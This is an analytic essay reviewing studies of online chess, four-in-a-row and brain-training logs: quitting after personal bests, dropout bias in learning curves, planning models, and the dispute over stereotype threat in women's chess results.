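Researchers can't randomly assign personal bests, so Anderson and Green compared players whose ratings ended up just below their old best with players who had just passed it. They used blitz games from 2000 to 2015, excluding computer accounts, players with fewer than 200 games and any game within 20 games of a player's previous record. The median player was 118 points below their best, and only one observation in 750 was a new best. There were about 284,000 new bests in total, or four per player.

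Players set a new best only after a good result, whereas many of those below their best have just lost. Anderson and Green therefore kept only the 101.5 million cases in which the player had won the previous game. Suppose two players with a best of 1600 both win at a rating of 1593. The first beats a slightly weaker opponent and gains 6 points, reaching 1599. The second beats a slightly stronger opponent and gains 8, reaching 1601 and setting a new best.

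A player counted as quitting if they began no new game within an hour. The chance of quitting jumped by 4.5 percentage points at the player's previous personal best, a relative increase of 20%. A 24-hour threshold gave a similar pattern.

| Players and records | Quit rate just below the old best | Increase just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Record at least 20 games old | 21.9% | 4.5 points |
| Record under 20 games old | 22.2% | 2.0 points |
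| Frequent players | 15.7% | 4.6 points |
| Less frequent players | 30.5% | 4.1 points |

The smaller jump in stopping after players beat a recent record makes sense if beating an old record means more to them. But players who beat a record they set a few games ago may also care less about records, since they kept playing after setting the last one.

Restricting the comparison to wins deals with the most obvious problem. Winning streaks, good moods and tiredness should be about the same one point below the old best as one point above, so they cannot produce a sudden jump. However, players may have chosen their opponents. Someone who needs 9 points for a record and plans to stop there could look for an opponent strong enough that a win would earn those points, which would put people who already intended to quit just above the line. Anderson and Green tested a related prediction, that being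 close to a personal best changes whom players choose to play, and found no support for it. The record therefore probably causes the jump in quitting.

It is unclear whether players stop after a personal best because they fear dropping back below it. A player who stops to protect a rating faces the same risk the next time they play. Among those who quit, the median break was 752 minutes for players one point short of their best and 816 minutes for players one point past it. Both are about the length of an overnight break, so many of these players may simply have chosen to end the day after a good result.

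The effect also accounts for very few decisions to stop. If players quit after about a fifth of their games, these data contain over 40 million stops, and new bests account for roughly 13,000 of them.

### Trying harder near the old best

The log does not record effort, so Anderson and Green compared how often players won with how often their ratings predicted they would. Players near their personal best normally do worse than predicted, because a rating goes up and down around a player's true skill and is probably too high when it is close to its peak.

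This shortfall grew as players got closer to their best, but stopped growing about 10 points away, roughly the distance at which one win could set a record. At the old best, players won about 1 percentage point more often than the earlier trend implied. Anderson and Green say they can't identify how players did this, but mention concentration, computer help and picking overrated opponents as possibilities.

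This evidence is weaker than the evidence on quitting because it depends on extending a trend line. Some players near their best are improving so fast that their ratings lag behind their skill, so they win more than predicted without trying harder. Anderson and Green also compared each player only with themselves, but that does not rule out spells of rapid improvement. A recent win might also make the next one more likely, but Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, found little evidence of such effects across all players.

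In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Green said that people tend to ease off after passing a goal. The games support only part of this. Players who had just set a personal best were more likely to stop, but those who continued did about as well as players just below their best. This fits the formula, because a player rated 1604 has as much at stake in the next game as a player rated 1596.

Laboratory experiments have given conflicting results on whether losses motivate more effort than equal gains. In *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, participants were willing to do more mental work to avoid a loss than to win the same amount. In *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making*, participants accepted or rejected gambles over how hard they would have to push in a reaching task, and a model without loss aversion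 fitted their choices best.

### Human psychology or the site's design

The server displayed each player's best rating prominently on their information page and sent them a text and sound notification when they set a new best. Only players who set a new best received the notification, so the comparison separates the effect of a new best from that of a win, but not from that of the notification. Some players may have stopped because the notification presented the new best as an achievement.

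Round-number ratings offer a partial check on whether quitting jumps without an announcement. Players whose ratings ended in 01 quit 3.5 percentage points more often than players whose ratings ended in 99, also a relative increase of 20%. Anderson and Green mention no announcement for passing a round number, so a visible rating may be enough to produce a jump. The effect would still depend on the site's design, since the site shows a rating next to each player's name in every game.

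The formula predicts that players just below a goal will be more eager to keep playing. Players did quit less often as they approached a round-number rating, but their quit rate stayed flat as they approached a personal best. Anderson and Green suspect that players did not realise how close they were to their best until the site announced it, whereas their current rating was always on the screen. That would explain the flat quit rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about effort, since players cannot try harder for a record without knowing that it is near. Perhaps a minority kept track of their best and produced the small rise in wins.

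In official tournament chess, ratings come from chess federations. González-Díaz, Palacios-Huerta and Abuín (2024), in *Personal bests and gender*, studied all 22 million official classical games, played by more than 250,000 people. They assumed that personal bests act as reference points, and found that men and women behave very differently around them, both in how well they play and in whether they go on competing. A single bonus ε for everyone would therefore be wrong. Male and female players may also differ in age, in the tournaments open to them and in why they compete, so the difference in behaviour need not come from how they feel about records.

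*How Men and Women Respond to Failure* follows 3,523 titled players through 286,140 games in a weekly online series of 11-round tournaments. After a loss, men played less accurately and were more likely to leave the tournament, while women played as well as before or better. The difference in quitting was short-lived, since men and women with the same past results were equally likely to enter another tournament in the longer run.

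### Players who stop after a win and players who stop after a loss

Personal bests are too rare to explain most stopping. In *Call it a Day*, Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili (2020) looked at the result of the last game instead. They divided 35.5 million blitz games by 13,027 Chess.com players into sessions separated by at least 30 minutes without play. For each player, they compared the share of wins in the last games of sessions with the share in games in the middle of sessions. If the result did not influence stopping, the two shares would be about the same.

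Win-stoppers were players whose share of wins was more than 5 percentage points higher in the last games of their sessions, and loss-stoppers were those whose share was more than 5 points lower. About 60% of players were loss-stoppers and 25% were win-stoppers. Some of these labels must be due to luck. For a player with 100 sessions and no tendency either way, the share of wins in last games has a standard error of 5 points, so about a third of such players would get a label. But most labels lasted. Of the 2017 loss-stoppers, 81% were loss-stoppers again in 2018, and 67% of the 2017 win-stoppers were win-stoppers again.

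Overall, the Chess.com players were about 20% less likely to stop after a win than after a loss. If players on the older server were similar, and Anderson and Green's comparison did not separate the effect of a new best from that of a win, it would have understated the jump in quitting after a new best. Researchers could also classify players as win-stoppers or loss-stoppers using only games far from their personal bests, then measure the jump separately for each group.

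Avoyan and colleagues built an economic model in which the pleasure of the next game changes by an amount l if the player has just lost. After each game the player compares the value of playing on with a randomly drawn alternative, such as dinner or sleep. With the distribution they assumed for these alternatives, the model gives

chance of stopping after a loss / chance of stopping after a win = e^(−l)

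The estimated l is 0.81 for win-stoppers and −0.70 for loss-stoppers. Win-stoppers are therefore less than half as likely to stop after a loss as after a win, while loss-stoppers are twice as likely to stop after a loss as after a win.

The model predicts when players stop but doesn't explain why, because l is estimated from how often they stop after wins and losses and restates that pattern as a preference. Avoyan and colleagues say they take no position on the psychology. Reference points might explain why some people stop after a win, but not why a larger group stops after a loss. Win-stoppers might keep playing after several losses because they believe a win is "due", and loss-stoppers might keep playing after a win because they believe in hot streaks. The researchers also tested whether players stop once their rating exceeds its level at the start of the session. A 12-point gain, the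 largest possible from one game, changed the chance of stopping by only about 2%.

They then used the model to propose that the site match loss-stoppers with weaker opponents and win-stoppers with stronger ones. Loss-stoppers would win more, win-stoppers would lose more, and both would play longer. A moderate version would increase the number of games by 5.44%, or nearly 80 a year for an average player. The published version, *Behavioral Market Design for Online Gaming Platforms* (2025), keeps this proposal. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) announces another study that favours matchmaking based on players' responses to recent results.

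The forecast assumes that an easy win affects a loss-stopper as much as a hard one does. In the log, players mostly beat people of about their own strength. If loss-stoppers play on after a win because it shows they are in form, beating a much weaker opponent may not have the same effect. Avoyan and colleagues acknowledge that players might behave differently if they noticed the change, so they prefer the moderate version.

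It is also unclear whether playing strength affects stopping. Green told Knowledge at Wharton that, in preliminary work, better players tended to leave after losing the first game of a session, while the weakest tried again. Avoyan and colleagues found both types of player at every rating, in similar proportions. The same question arises for dropout in the game four-in-a-row.

### Resigning in the middle of a game

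Chess players can also quit during a game, by resigning. *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess* (Purohit and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes stopping, when a person no longer wants to continue, from quitting, when a person wants to continue but gives up. It uses resignation as a measure of quitting. Its main sample has 218 Lichess players and 406,098 slow games from 2020, or more than 1,800 games per player. That is about thirteen times the average in the full dataset, and the paper does not explain the difference.

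The researchers used a survival model, which estimates the risk that a player resigns at each point in a game, given that they have not resigned yet. The risk was 13% lower for higher-rated players and 23% lower with a larger rating difference between the opponents. They conclude that players persevere when they are highly skilled, face stronger opponents or are in a bad position.

The comparison does not establish this, because the sample includes games that the player won. Someone who is winning has no reason to resign, and stronger players win more often. The paper does not make clear whose rating is subtracted from whose, so the rating difference could simply show that people rarely resign against weaker opponents. A test of perseverance should compare players in equally bad positions.

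The findings on past quitting are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, a history of quitting makes players more likely to quit again, but in the main results each increase in past resignations goes with a 4% lower risk. More time since the last resignation goes with a 7% lower risk, so a recent resignation goes with a higher risk. The researchers nevertheless interpret a recent resignation as protection against quitting again.

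Purohit and Srivastava also report that players play more after resigning, which they call loss-hunting. They compared the number of games in the week after a resignation with the player's weekly average. Busy weeks contain more games and therefore more resignations, which alone could produce the result. Suppose someone plays 18 games a week for several months and then 2 a week for just as long, an average of 10, and resigns one game in ten at random. Nine in ten of their resignations fall in the busy months, so the week after a resignation contains about 16 games on average, even though resigning has no effect on how much they play.

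The researchers tried to ask players in the sample why they resigned but got no reports, and they present their own account of the players' thinking as speculation. A better comparison would use players who were equally active before the game and lost from similar positions, some by resigning and some by checkmate.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The last result and the player's type are much more useful than a rare personal best for forecasting whether someone will play another game. Anderson and Green's comparison offers better evidence of a cause, but that cause could be fear of dropping back, satisfaction at reaching a goal or the site's announcement.

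A chess site could test whether announcing a new personal best makes players quit by withholding the announcement from a random half of those who set one. If the jump in quitting disappears in that half, the announcement caused it. With about 1,500 new bests in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 percentage points in the quitting rate. Chess.com hosted around 3 million games a day when Avoyan and colleagues collected their data. If new bests are as common there as on the older server, it would have about 8,000 a day. A second experiment could hide the best rating from players' profiles, although some players would still remember theirs.

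To test whether players stop after a personal best out of fear or satisfaction, the site could offer a random half of the players who have just set a record one game that cannot lower their rating. Players who stop because they are afraid of dropping back should accept, while those who are satisfied should still leave. The offer might tempt anyone to play another game, so the site should also make it to a random half of players after ordinary wins. If the offer increases the share of players who continue by much more after a record than after an ordinary win, fear of losing the new rating is part of the reason they stop.

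## Planning and dropout in four-in-a-row

Researchers who want to measure how people improve also need to know why players stop, because a log contains later games only from those who stayed. Psychologists at New York University faced this problem when studying planning with a board game called four-in-a-row, which more than 1.2 million people have played on a phone app.

Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is not over, far too many for anyone to work through.

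van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, wanted a game between chess and the usual laboratory tasks. Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to estimate how many moves ahead a person is thinking. Most laboratory planning tasks are so short that a beginner can plan as far as an expert. Four-in-a-row let them ask whether better players look further ahead or just recognise good moves, the question Carlson later examined in chess with Maia-3.

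### How the planning model chooses a move

The researchers wrote a program that plays four-in-a-row in the way they think people do. It starts by giving a position a rough value from the patterns on the board:

- two adjacent pieces with room to complete a line
- two separated pieces with room to complete a line
- three pieces with the fourth square empty
- a completed line

Each pattern has a weight. The player's own patterns add to the position's value and the opponent's subtract from it, and pieces near the centre earn a bonus. If a three has weight 4 and a two has weight 1, a player with one three and two twos, facing an opponent with three twos, gets 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 from patterns. The model also multiplies the pattern weights of whoever moves next by a constant, because that player can win immediately with a three, while the other player's three can still be blocked.

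The model then looks ahead. Suppose Black has two candidate moves with rough values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the more promising one first and finds that White's best reply reduces its value to 0.3. The other move now looks better, so the model examines it next. This method, best-first search, always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. After each step the model has a fixed chance of stopping. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest value.

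A few additions make the model's play less perfect and more human. It prunes, or discards, any move whose value is too far below that of the best alternative. It adds a random error to every value. Before each move it also ignores some patterns at random, as a person might overlook a line at the far end of the board, and it occasionally plays a random move. The model has 10 adjustable numbers, which the researchers set separately for each person to best predict that person's moves.

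Planning depth is the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides in the tree of possibilities built by the model that best imitates a player. It measures the player's own thinking only if the model works roughly as the player does.

### Laboratory tests of the model

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other in pairs. The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to, whereas picking an empty square at random would be right only a few per cent of the time.

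Tests on other kinds of behaviour give stronger evidence about whether people plan as the model does. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model only to moves, then used the size of its search to predict how long each person would take to move. The average correlation was 0.35. They also tracked the eyes of ten players and found a correlation of 0.54 between the squares the model visited during its search and the squares people looked at. Branches up to seven moves deep contributed to this match, so it did not come only from people looking at squares where they might move next. In another test, 30 people familiar with the game watched clips and judged whether humans or the model were playing. They were right 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

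To study learning, the researchers had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions. The participants gained an average of 90 Elo points between the first session and the last. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights that players gave to the patterns got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. These three measures do not account for the remaining 15 or so points.

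To test the depth measure itself, the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. Estimated depth rose by about 0.6 of a move between the shortest limit and the longest, as it should if the measure reflects how much people think. But the participants did not play better with more time. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching further. It is not obvious why people would miss more when they have more time. The model estimates both depth and overlooked patterns from the same moves, so a fault in the model could distort both.

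### A thousand players on the app

The app company Peak released a decorated version of the game, with the board turned upright. Users always moved first and played against a version of the planning model, which the app chose from seven classes of strength based on the user's past results. As on chess sites, this matching keeps the win rate from showing how much a player has improved. But because these opponents never improve or leave, ratings calculated against them show a player's progress, which ratings on a site where the human opponents are also learning may not.

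The data contain 10,874,547 games by 1,234,844 users, or about nine games each. For their study of expertise, van Opheusden and colleagues picked 1,000 users at random from those with at least 100 games, and fitted the model separately to each block of 20 games. Every block includes all 1,000 users, so the rise in skill cannot come from a changing mix of players. The results describe only the small minority who liked the game enough to play it at least 100 times.

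Over these 100 games, the trends amount to a gain of about 90 Elo points, similar to the gain in the laboratory, and an increase of 0.9 moves in planning depth. The share of overlooked patterns fell by about two percentage points. The extra depth did not come from users taking longer over their moves.

The app players started out worse at judging positions than the laboratory participants. The researchers measured this by the correlation between the rough value that a player's weights give to positions and the results of those positions under perfect play. The laboratory participants scored 0.53 in their first session and did not improve afterwards, whereas the app players scored 0.48 in their first 20 games and did improve. From the laboratory data alone, a reader could conclude that practice does not improve people's judgement of positions in this game. The researchers suggest that the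 laboratory participants may have had nothing left to learn about the patterns.

Differences between the two groups of players may explain the lower start, since the laboratory recruited through a university's psychology department and personal contacts. But the app players also saw a different board, always moved first and played when and where they liked, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the people from that of the setting.

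The estimated depths, 4 to 6 moves in both settings, are higher than those in earlier studies and in participants' own reports. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons. The model's random errors accumulate along each line of play, so only the first few moves are firmly planned. The model also stops searching at random, often continuing after its choice is settled, while people stop more sensibly. The estimates drop under a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change. Nobody can tell from the moves alone exactly when people stop searching, so the absolute depths mean little, but depth increased with expertise under every version of the rule the researchers tried.

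### Which players stop

Choosing only people with at least 100 games avoids the problem of dropout because it excludes nearly everyone who dropped out. In 2022 two members of the team, Ionatan Kuperwajs and Wei Ji Ma, studied dropout in the records of all 1,234,844 users. They found that stronger players were more likely to stop, and that players who had played more games were less likely to. They also fitted the planning model to 1,000 users to see what changes as players improve.

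Their joint model has one rule for how a player's rating changes and another for whether the player stops:

rating after the next game = rating now + change from that game

chance of stopping = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × rating + b₂ × games played

The second rule is a logistic regression, the standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to several measurements. It models the odds of stopping, which are the chance of stopping divided by the chance of going on. Suppose, for illustration, that b₁ is 0.00063 and b₂ is −0.02. A rating 100 points higher multiplies the odds by e^0.063, raising them about 6.5%, and 20 more games multiply them by e^(−0.4), cutting them by about a third. If a player has a 10% chance of stopping after a game, 100 more rating points raise it to 10.6%, while 20 more games lower it to 6.9%. It would take more than 600 extra rating points to offset the effect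 of 20 more games.

Among four-in-a-row players with equal experience, the stronger ones leave slightly more often. Those who remain are therefore slightly weaker than the full group would have been, which makes the average learning curve too flat. With the illustrative values of b₁ and b₂, this bias would be small. If players' ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the remaining players would be about 13 points weaker on average than the full group would have been by the time nine in ten have left. By comparison, the committed app players gained 90 points over 100 games.

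Despite this, people who play more games can end up stronger. In the invented game below, each of the 2,000 players gains one point of strength per game. Half start at 0 and half at 20, and the stronger half are more likely to stop early.

| | Stop after 10 games | Stop after 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 | 500 players, finish at 10 | 500 players, finish at 50 |
| Start at 20 | 600 players, finish at 30 | 400 players, finish at 70 |
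| Average final strength | 20.9 | 58.9 |

The players who stayed practised more, so they were far stronger at the end than those who quit. If everyone had stayed for 50 games, the average would have been 60, so dropout lowers the curve by about one point. An analyst who compared final strength with games played, and ignored how experience affects both, might conclude that weak players quit.

Users most inclined to leave tend to go early, which could explain the lower odds of stopping after more games even if nobody grows attached to the game. Suppose half of all users have a 50% chance of leaving after every game and the other half a 10% chance. Overall, 30% leave after the first game, 24% of the rest after the second and 19% after the third, although each user's chance of leaving stays the same.

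The effect of strength also has several possible causes. Good players may run out of challenge, since the app has only seven classes of opponent, or people may stop after a win, as many Axon players did after a high score. When a user has played only nine games, a high rating mostly reflects a few recent wins, so strength and recent success are hard to separate. A first step toward distinguishing these explanations would be to compare users who have reached the strongest opponents with equally rated users who have not.

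### Dropout in cognitive training

In other games, the weaker players leave. In *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions*, Steyvers and Benjamin (2019) studied Lumosity, a website of short games marketed as brain training. Most users in their data were over 50. In Lost in Migration, the player reports which way a bird is pointing and ignores the birds around it. In Ebb and Flow, the player switches between two rules, and in Memory Match, the player decides whether a card is the same as the one shown two cards earlier. They counted correct answers in each 45- or 60-second round.

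The study compared users who quit a game after 30 to 50 rounds with users who played at least 100. For Memory Match, which people played less, it compared those who quit after 15 to 25 rounds with those who played at least 60. The table gives average correct answers shortly before the early quitters began to leave.

| | Ages 21–30, left early | Ages 21–30, stayed | Ages 61–70, left early | Ages 61–70, stayed |
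|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Migration | 67.7 | 67.1 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| Ebb and Flow | 75.3 | 73.3 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Memory Match | 63.9 | 65.4 | 37.7 | 43.6 |

Among people in their sixties, those who left early were worse at all three games. Among people in their twenties, the differences were small, and early leavers were better at Ebb and Flow. An average curve therefore makes older people appear to improve more than they do, and comparing the curves of young and old mixes the effects of age and dropout.

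To correct the curves, Steyvers and Benjamin fitted a learning formula to each person's scores and used it to estimate what the leavers would have scored had they continued. They tried two formulas: the power curve that Stafford and Vaci also discuss, and an exponential curve, which levels off sooner. To choose between them, they took people who had played at least 150 rounds, fitted each formula to only the first 20, 40 or 100 rounds, and predicted the scores in later rounds. The exponential curve usually predicted scores that were too low, and the power curve was clearly more accurate when fitted to 40 rounds or more. With the leavers' scores filled in, the average curves rose less, especially for older people.

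This check uses people who stayed, because only they have later scores to compare. The correction assumes that leavers would have followed the same kind of curve. Steyvers and Benjamin say it is unclear whether people leave because they are doing badly, or do badly because they have lost interest and are about to leave. In the second case, someone persuaded to continue might have recovered, and the filled-in scores would be too low. Part of the result also depends on the formula used for the curve. At the point where people began to leave Lost in Migration, adults aged 21 to 40 who left early were improving more slowly than those who stayed according to the exponential curve, but slightly faster according to the power curve.

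Someone who played on the last day of the records has not necessarily quit, so Steyvers and Benjamin removed everyone active in the final 100 days. This excluded 16% of the users but about half of all rounds, because the most devoted players were the most likely to still be playing. The study's curves therefore describe people who eventually quit.

Filling in missing scores estimates how the average person would have improved without dropout. The joint model for four-in-a-row instead treats stopping as part of the behaviour, so it can simulate players who learn and leave, which researchers can compare with the real log. Steyvers and Benjamin themselves say that a full account of their data needs a joint model of learning and dropout.

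### Using neural networks to find what the model misses

When the planning model fails to predict a move, either the model lacks something or the player did something unpredictable. As in chess, most positions after the first few moves occur only once, so a table of the moves people made in each position can't distinguish the two. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews an alternative in which researchers train a neural network to predict people's moves, then look for positions where its predictions differ from the planning model's. The network learns patterns from millions of games without researchers having to specify them, so a large difference suggests that people do something systematic that the planning model doesn't capture.

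Members of the four-in-a-row team applied the method to the app data. They trained 25 networks of increasing size on 90% of the games, stopping when larger ones brought almost no improvement. The best network predicted 41.7% of moves in games it had not seen, with a log score of −1.87 per move. The planning model, fitted with the same parameters for all users, predicted 34.9% and scored −2.17.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the model's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a crude baseline that it captures. Users made about 7.6 moves per game, so the board typically had between 25 and 30 empty squares and random guessing would score about −3.3. The planning model achieves (3.3 − 2.17)/(3.3 − 1.87), or about 79%, of the network's improvement over guessing. That is high for an interpretable model with 10 parameters.

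The team looked at the positions with the largest differences, grouped them by hand and added one mechanism to the model for each of three groups.

Users often opened in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic advantage. Adding a bonus for corners on the first move improved the predictions only slightly.

The model also often failed to block an opponent who was about to win, a mistake that users did not make systematically. When an attacking move elsewhere had a high value, the blocking move's value was so much lower that the model pruned it before looking ahead, so the search did not show that failing to block would lose the game. The researchers gave immediate threats by the opponent a separate weight. Together with the corner bonus, this improved the log score by 0.03, about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network.

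Finally, users sometimes built or blocked lines near the edge that had no room to reach four. Adding these lines to the model's patterns did not further improve its predictions, so the data give no reason to think people use such lines to evaluate the board.

The change to blocking improved the explanation as well as the prediction. It revealed a specific error in the account of how people search, and it implies that people notice an immediate threat without looking ahead, which researchers can test elsewhere. The corner bonus only describes where people start. It might fail on a new board with its corners in unusual places, because nobody knows whether users like corners, the upper left of a screen or the place where their thumb is.

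About nine tenths of the gap remains, but some of it may not involve planning. The network can infer something about the user from the board. For example, aimlessly scattered pieces probably indicate a weak player, and the network can adjust its next prediction accordingly. The planning model uses the same parameter values for every user and evaluates each position independently, so it can't make this adjustment. Fitting it to individual users, as van Opheusden and colleagues did for their 1,000 players, might close some of the gap without any new mechanism.

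### Deeper planning or better recognition

The improved model may also affect the finding that experts plan further ahead. The team fitted it to the pooled moves of all users, which leaves open whether it would change the estimates of each person's planning depth. If the original model mishandled blocking, its other parameter estimates may partly reflect a player's skill at blocking.

A pattern missing from the model could distort its estimates of planning depth in the same way. For example, a move that creates two threats at once wins because the opponent can block only one. An experienced player may recognise this on sight, but the model only adds up the values of the two threats and may need to search three moves ahead to find the win. Its estimate of planning depth could therefore rise only because a player has learned to spot double threats. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that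 they cannot rule out missing patterns. They found that depth still increased with expertise under several alternative versions of the model, but all of those versions may lack the same pattern.

The researchers' own explanation combines recognition and planning. They showed board positions for 10 seconds to 19 people who had completed the five learning sessions and 19 newcomers, then asked both groups to rebuild the positions from memory. The experienced players were better at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses. The researchers suggest that people who see these patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents the result as evidence about search in the long dispute over whether expertise comes from recognition or from looking ahead.

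Researchers have since used the model to study other groups. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* applies it to patients with damage to part of the brain behind the forehead, to find out which component of planning the damage affects. If the damage changed only one component, that would be better evidence that the components are real than any gain in predicting app users' moves.

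The four-in-a-row model fits complete beginners less well. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented or adapted 121 board games in which players try to make, or avoid making, a line of pieces. They asked 238 people to judge from the rules alone how likely each side was to win. A model that looks only one move ahead, and scores moves by progress towards its own goal and by blocking the opponent's, explained 81% of the variation in these judgements between games. That is about as much as any model could explain, given how inconsistent the judgements were. A version based on the four-in-a-row model, which searches about five moves ahead, explained 65%.

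The app players had an estimated depth of more than five in their first 20 games, which is hard to reconcile with people looking one move ahead. The tasks differ, since judging whether a game is fair may require quickly imagining several whole games, while choosing a move allows time to think about one position. Twenty games may also be enough to learn to look further ahead. But the single-step model includes blocking as a basic goal, which the networks showed was missing from the four-in-a-row model. Some of the depth estimated for beginners may have compensated for the model's lack of this simpler ability.

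Researchers could test this without recruiting anyone by writing a program that always looks the same number of moves ahead. They could then fit the original planning model to its games with and without the ability to recognise double threats and blocks on sight. If the estimated planning depth were higher with this ability, part of the increase in the app data could also come from recognition.

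## Do women play worse against men? A dispute over chess records

Most of the studies so far used ratings to measure skill. Researchers disagree about whether women in tournament chess play worse against men than against women of the same strength, and much of the disagreement comes from the ratings themselves. Some researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same games.

The hypothesis behind the dispute is stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. On this account, worrying about the stereotype uses up some of the attention that the task needs. Psychologists first proposed the hypothesis to help explain Black Americans' scores on intelligence tests, and later applied it to women in mathematics. Chess looks like a good place to test it because only about one in eight internationally rated players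 is a woman, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov both told journalists that men were better at the game, and tournament opponents sit face to face.

### Two small studies with large effects

In *A Naturalistic Study of Stereotype Threat in Young Female Chess Players*, Rothgerber and Wolsiefer (2014) analysed the results of 219 girls in 12 school tournaments in the United States. They reported that girls playing boys achieved 83% of the success that the two players' ratings predicted. At that rate, a girl expected to score five points in ten games would score about four. The shortfall was largest among the youngest children. According to Scientific American, the researchers also included a comparison group of boys to check whether everybody does worse against boys.

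Maass, D'Ettole and Cadinu (2008) ran an experiment in which 42 women and 42 men of similar strength played each other online. According to *Gender differences* (De Sousa and Hollard, 2015), women won half of their games when they did not know their opponent's gender, but only a quarter after the researchers reminded them of the stereotype and told them they were facing a man. The difference disappeared when women wrongly believed their opponent was a woman.

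A player who scores 25% instead of 50% is performing about 190 points worse under the rating formula, a drop several times larger than any estimate from tournament records. With 42 women, the share of games won has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the true drop could be much smaller. Journals are also more likely to publish a small study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. A large meta-analysis, reported by PsyPost, found that stereotype threat probably has a negligible to small effect on adults in conditions like those of high-stakes tests.

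### Stafford's five and a half million games

Stafford (2018), in *Female chess players outperform expectations when playing men*, looked at whether women play worse against men, using tournament records from FIDE, the international chess federation. The analysis covers 5,558,110 games played between January 2008 and August 2015 by 150,977 men and 16,158 women.

Stafford fitted a curve to the 4.66 million games between two men to estimate White's average score at each rating difference, then used it as the expected result for all other games. If stereotype threat harms women's play, they should score below the curve against men, especially stronger men. They scored above it at every rating difference.

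Stafford then compared each woman's results against men with her own results against women. Relative to expectation, women scored on average 1.4 points more per hundred games against men than against women (95% interval 1.0 to 1.7), the opposite of the hypothesised effect. The difference did not vary with a woman's year of birth or with the share of women among her country's players, although stereotype threat should be worse where women have fewer role models.

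Stafford suggested that men might be playing worse because they underestimate women or are afraid of losing to them. As a check, the study counted how often a player lost to someone rated at least 500 points lower. Among games with a rating gap that large, the stronger player lost 3.18% of those between men and 2.83% of those between women, compared with 3.70% of mixed games where the man was stronger and 3.51% where the woman was. Upsets were more common in mixed games whichever player was stronger, which does not fit the idea that only men play worse.

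### Ratings that lag behind young players

Two commentaries disputed the result. *Female Chess Players Do Underperform When Playing Against Men* used Stafford's data and could reproduce the main result only by ignoring the opponent's age. When the analysis included both players' ages, the effect reversed, and analyses of other data showed the same pattern.

Age matters because a rating reflects past results. A teenager who has improved quickly is stronger than their rating, and many women in the records are young. De Sousa and Hollard analysed 3.27 million FIDE games from the same supplier as Stafford's. The women were 22.4 years old on average and the men 36.3. Many women stop playing before 30, while men tend to stay longer and more often take up competitive chess as adults.

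Suppose a young woman is rated 1800 but her true strength is 1850. She plays two opponents who are also rated 1800. One is an older man whose true strength is 1800, and the other is a young woman whose true strength is 1850.

| Opponent rated 1800 | True strength | Score predicted by ratings | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older man | 1800 | 50% | 57% |
| Young woman | 1850 | 50% | 50% |

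She seems to play seven percentage points better against men, although her opponent's gender doesn't affect her play. This false effect is five times as large as the 0.014 Stafford found. Stafford's whole effect would appear if female opponents were underrated by only about ten points more than male opponents.

Comparing each woman with herself does not remove this bias. Her outdated rating makes her results look better against everyone, but the two errors cancel when her opponent is also young and underrated. The bias therefore depends mainly on the opponent's age, so checking whether the effect varies with the woman's year of birth would probably not reveal it.

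Ratings can stay out of date for years. With K = 15, the value that applied to most players in 2012, a player 50 points stronger than their rating gains about one point per game against accurately rated opponents with the same rating. De Sousa and Hollard put the average at 38 games a year, which would add about 41 points. A junior who improves by 41 points every year would therefore stay 50 points underrated until the improvement slows.

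De Sousa and Hollard found that, among players with the same rating, each extra year of age lowered the expected score by as much as losing 2.7 rating points. A woman 14 years younger than her opponent would therefore have an advantage of about 37 points. After adjusting for both players' ages, they found that women played against men as if their ratings were about 20 points lower. Without that adjustment, the age advantage would outweigh the handicap, and women would appear to do better against men.

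### Running many analyses instead of one

The other commentary, by the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and colleagues, also began by reproducing Stafford's result. According to Doggers, in *Women Perform Worse When Playing Men, New Study Shows*, they then ran a multiverse analysis, in which most of the analyses showed women doing worse against men than their ratings predicted. The shortfall was especially large in rapid and blitz games, which Stafford's analysis of standard games did not cover.

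Any analysis of observational data involves choices that reasonable researchers would make differently, such as whether to adjust for the opponent's age or drop players with few games. Eight such yes-or-no choices produce 256 possible analyses. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all or many of these combinations and report the whole range of results. This makes it harder to report only the version that supports a favoured conclusion, and readers can see which choices change the answer.

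Analytic choices also affect the results of experiments. Booth (2025), in *An Investigation of Stereotype Threat as an Insight into the Replication Crisis*, tested women on a task that required clicking accurately on targets. Stereotype threat did not seem to lower their performance significantly, but the strength of the result varied with the outcome measure and which experimenters Booth included.

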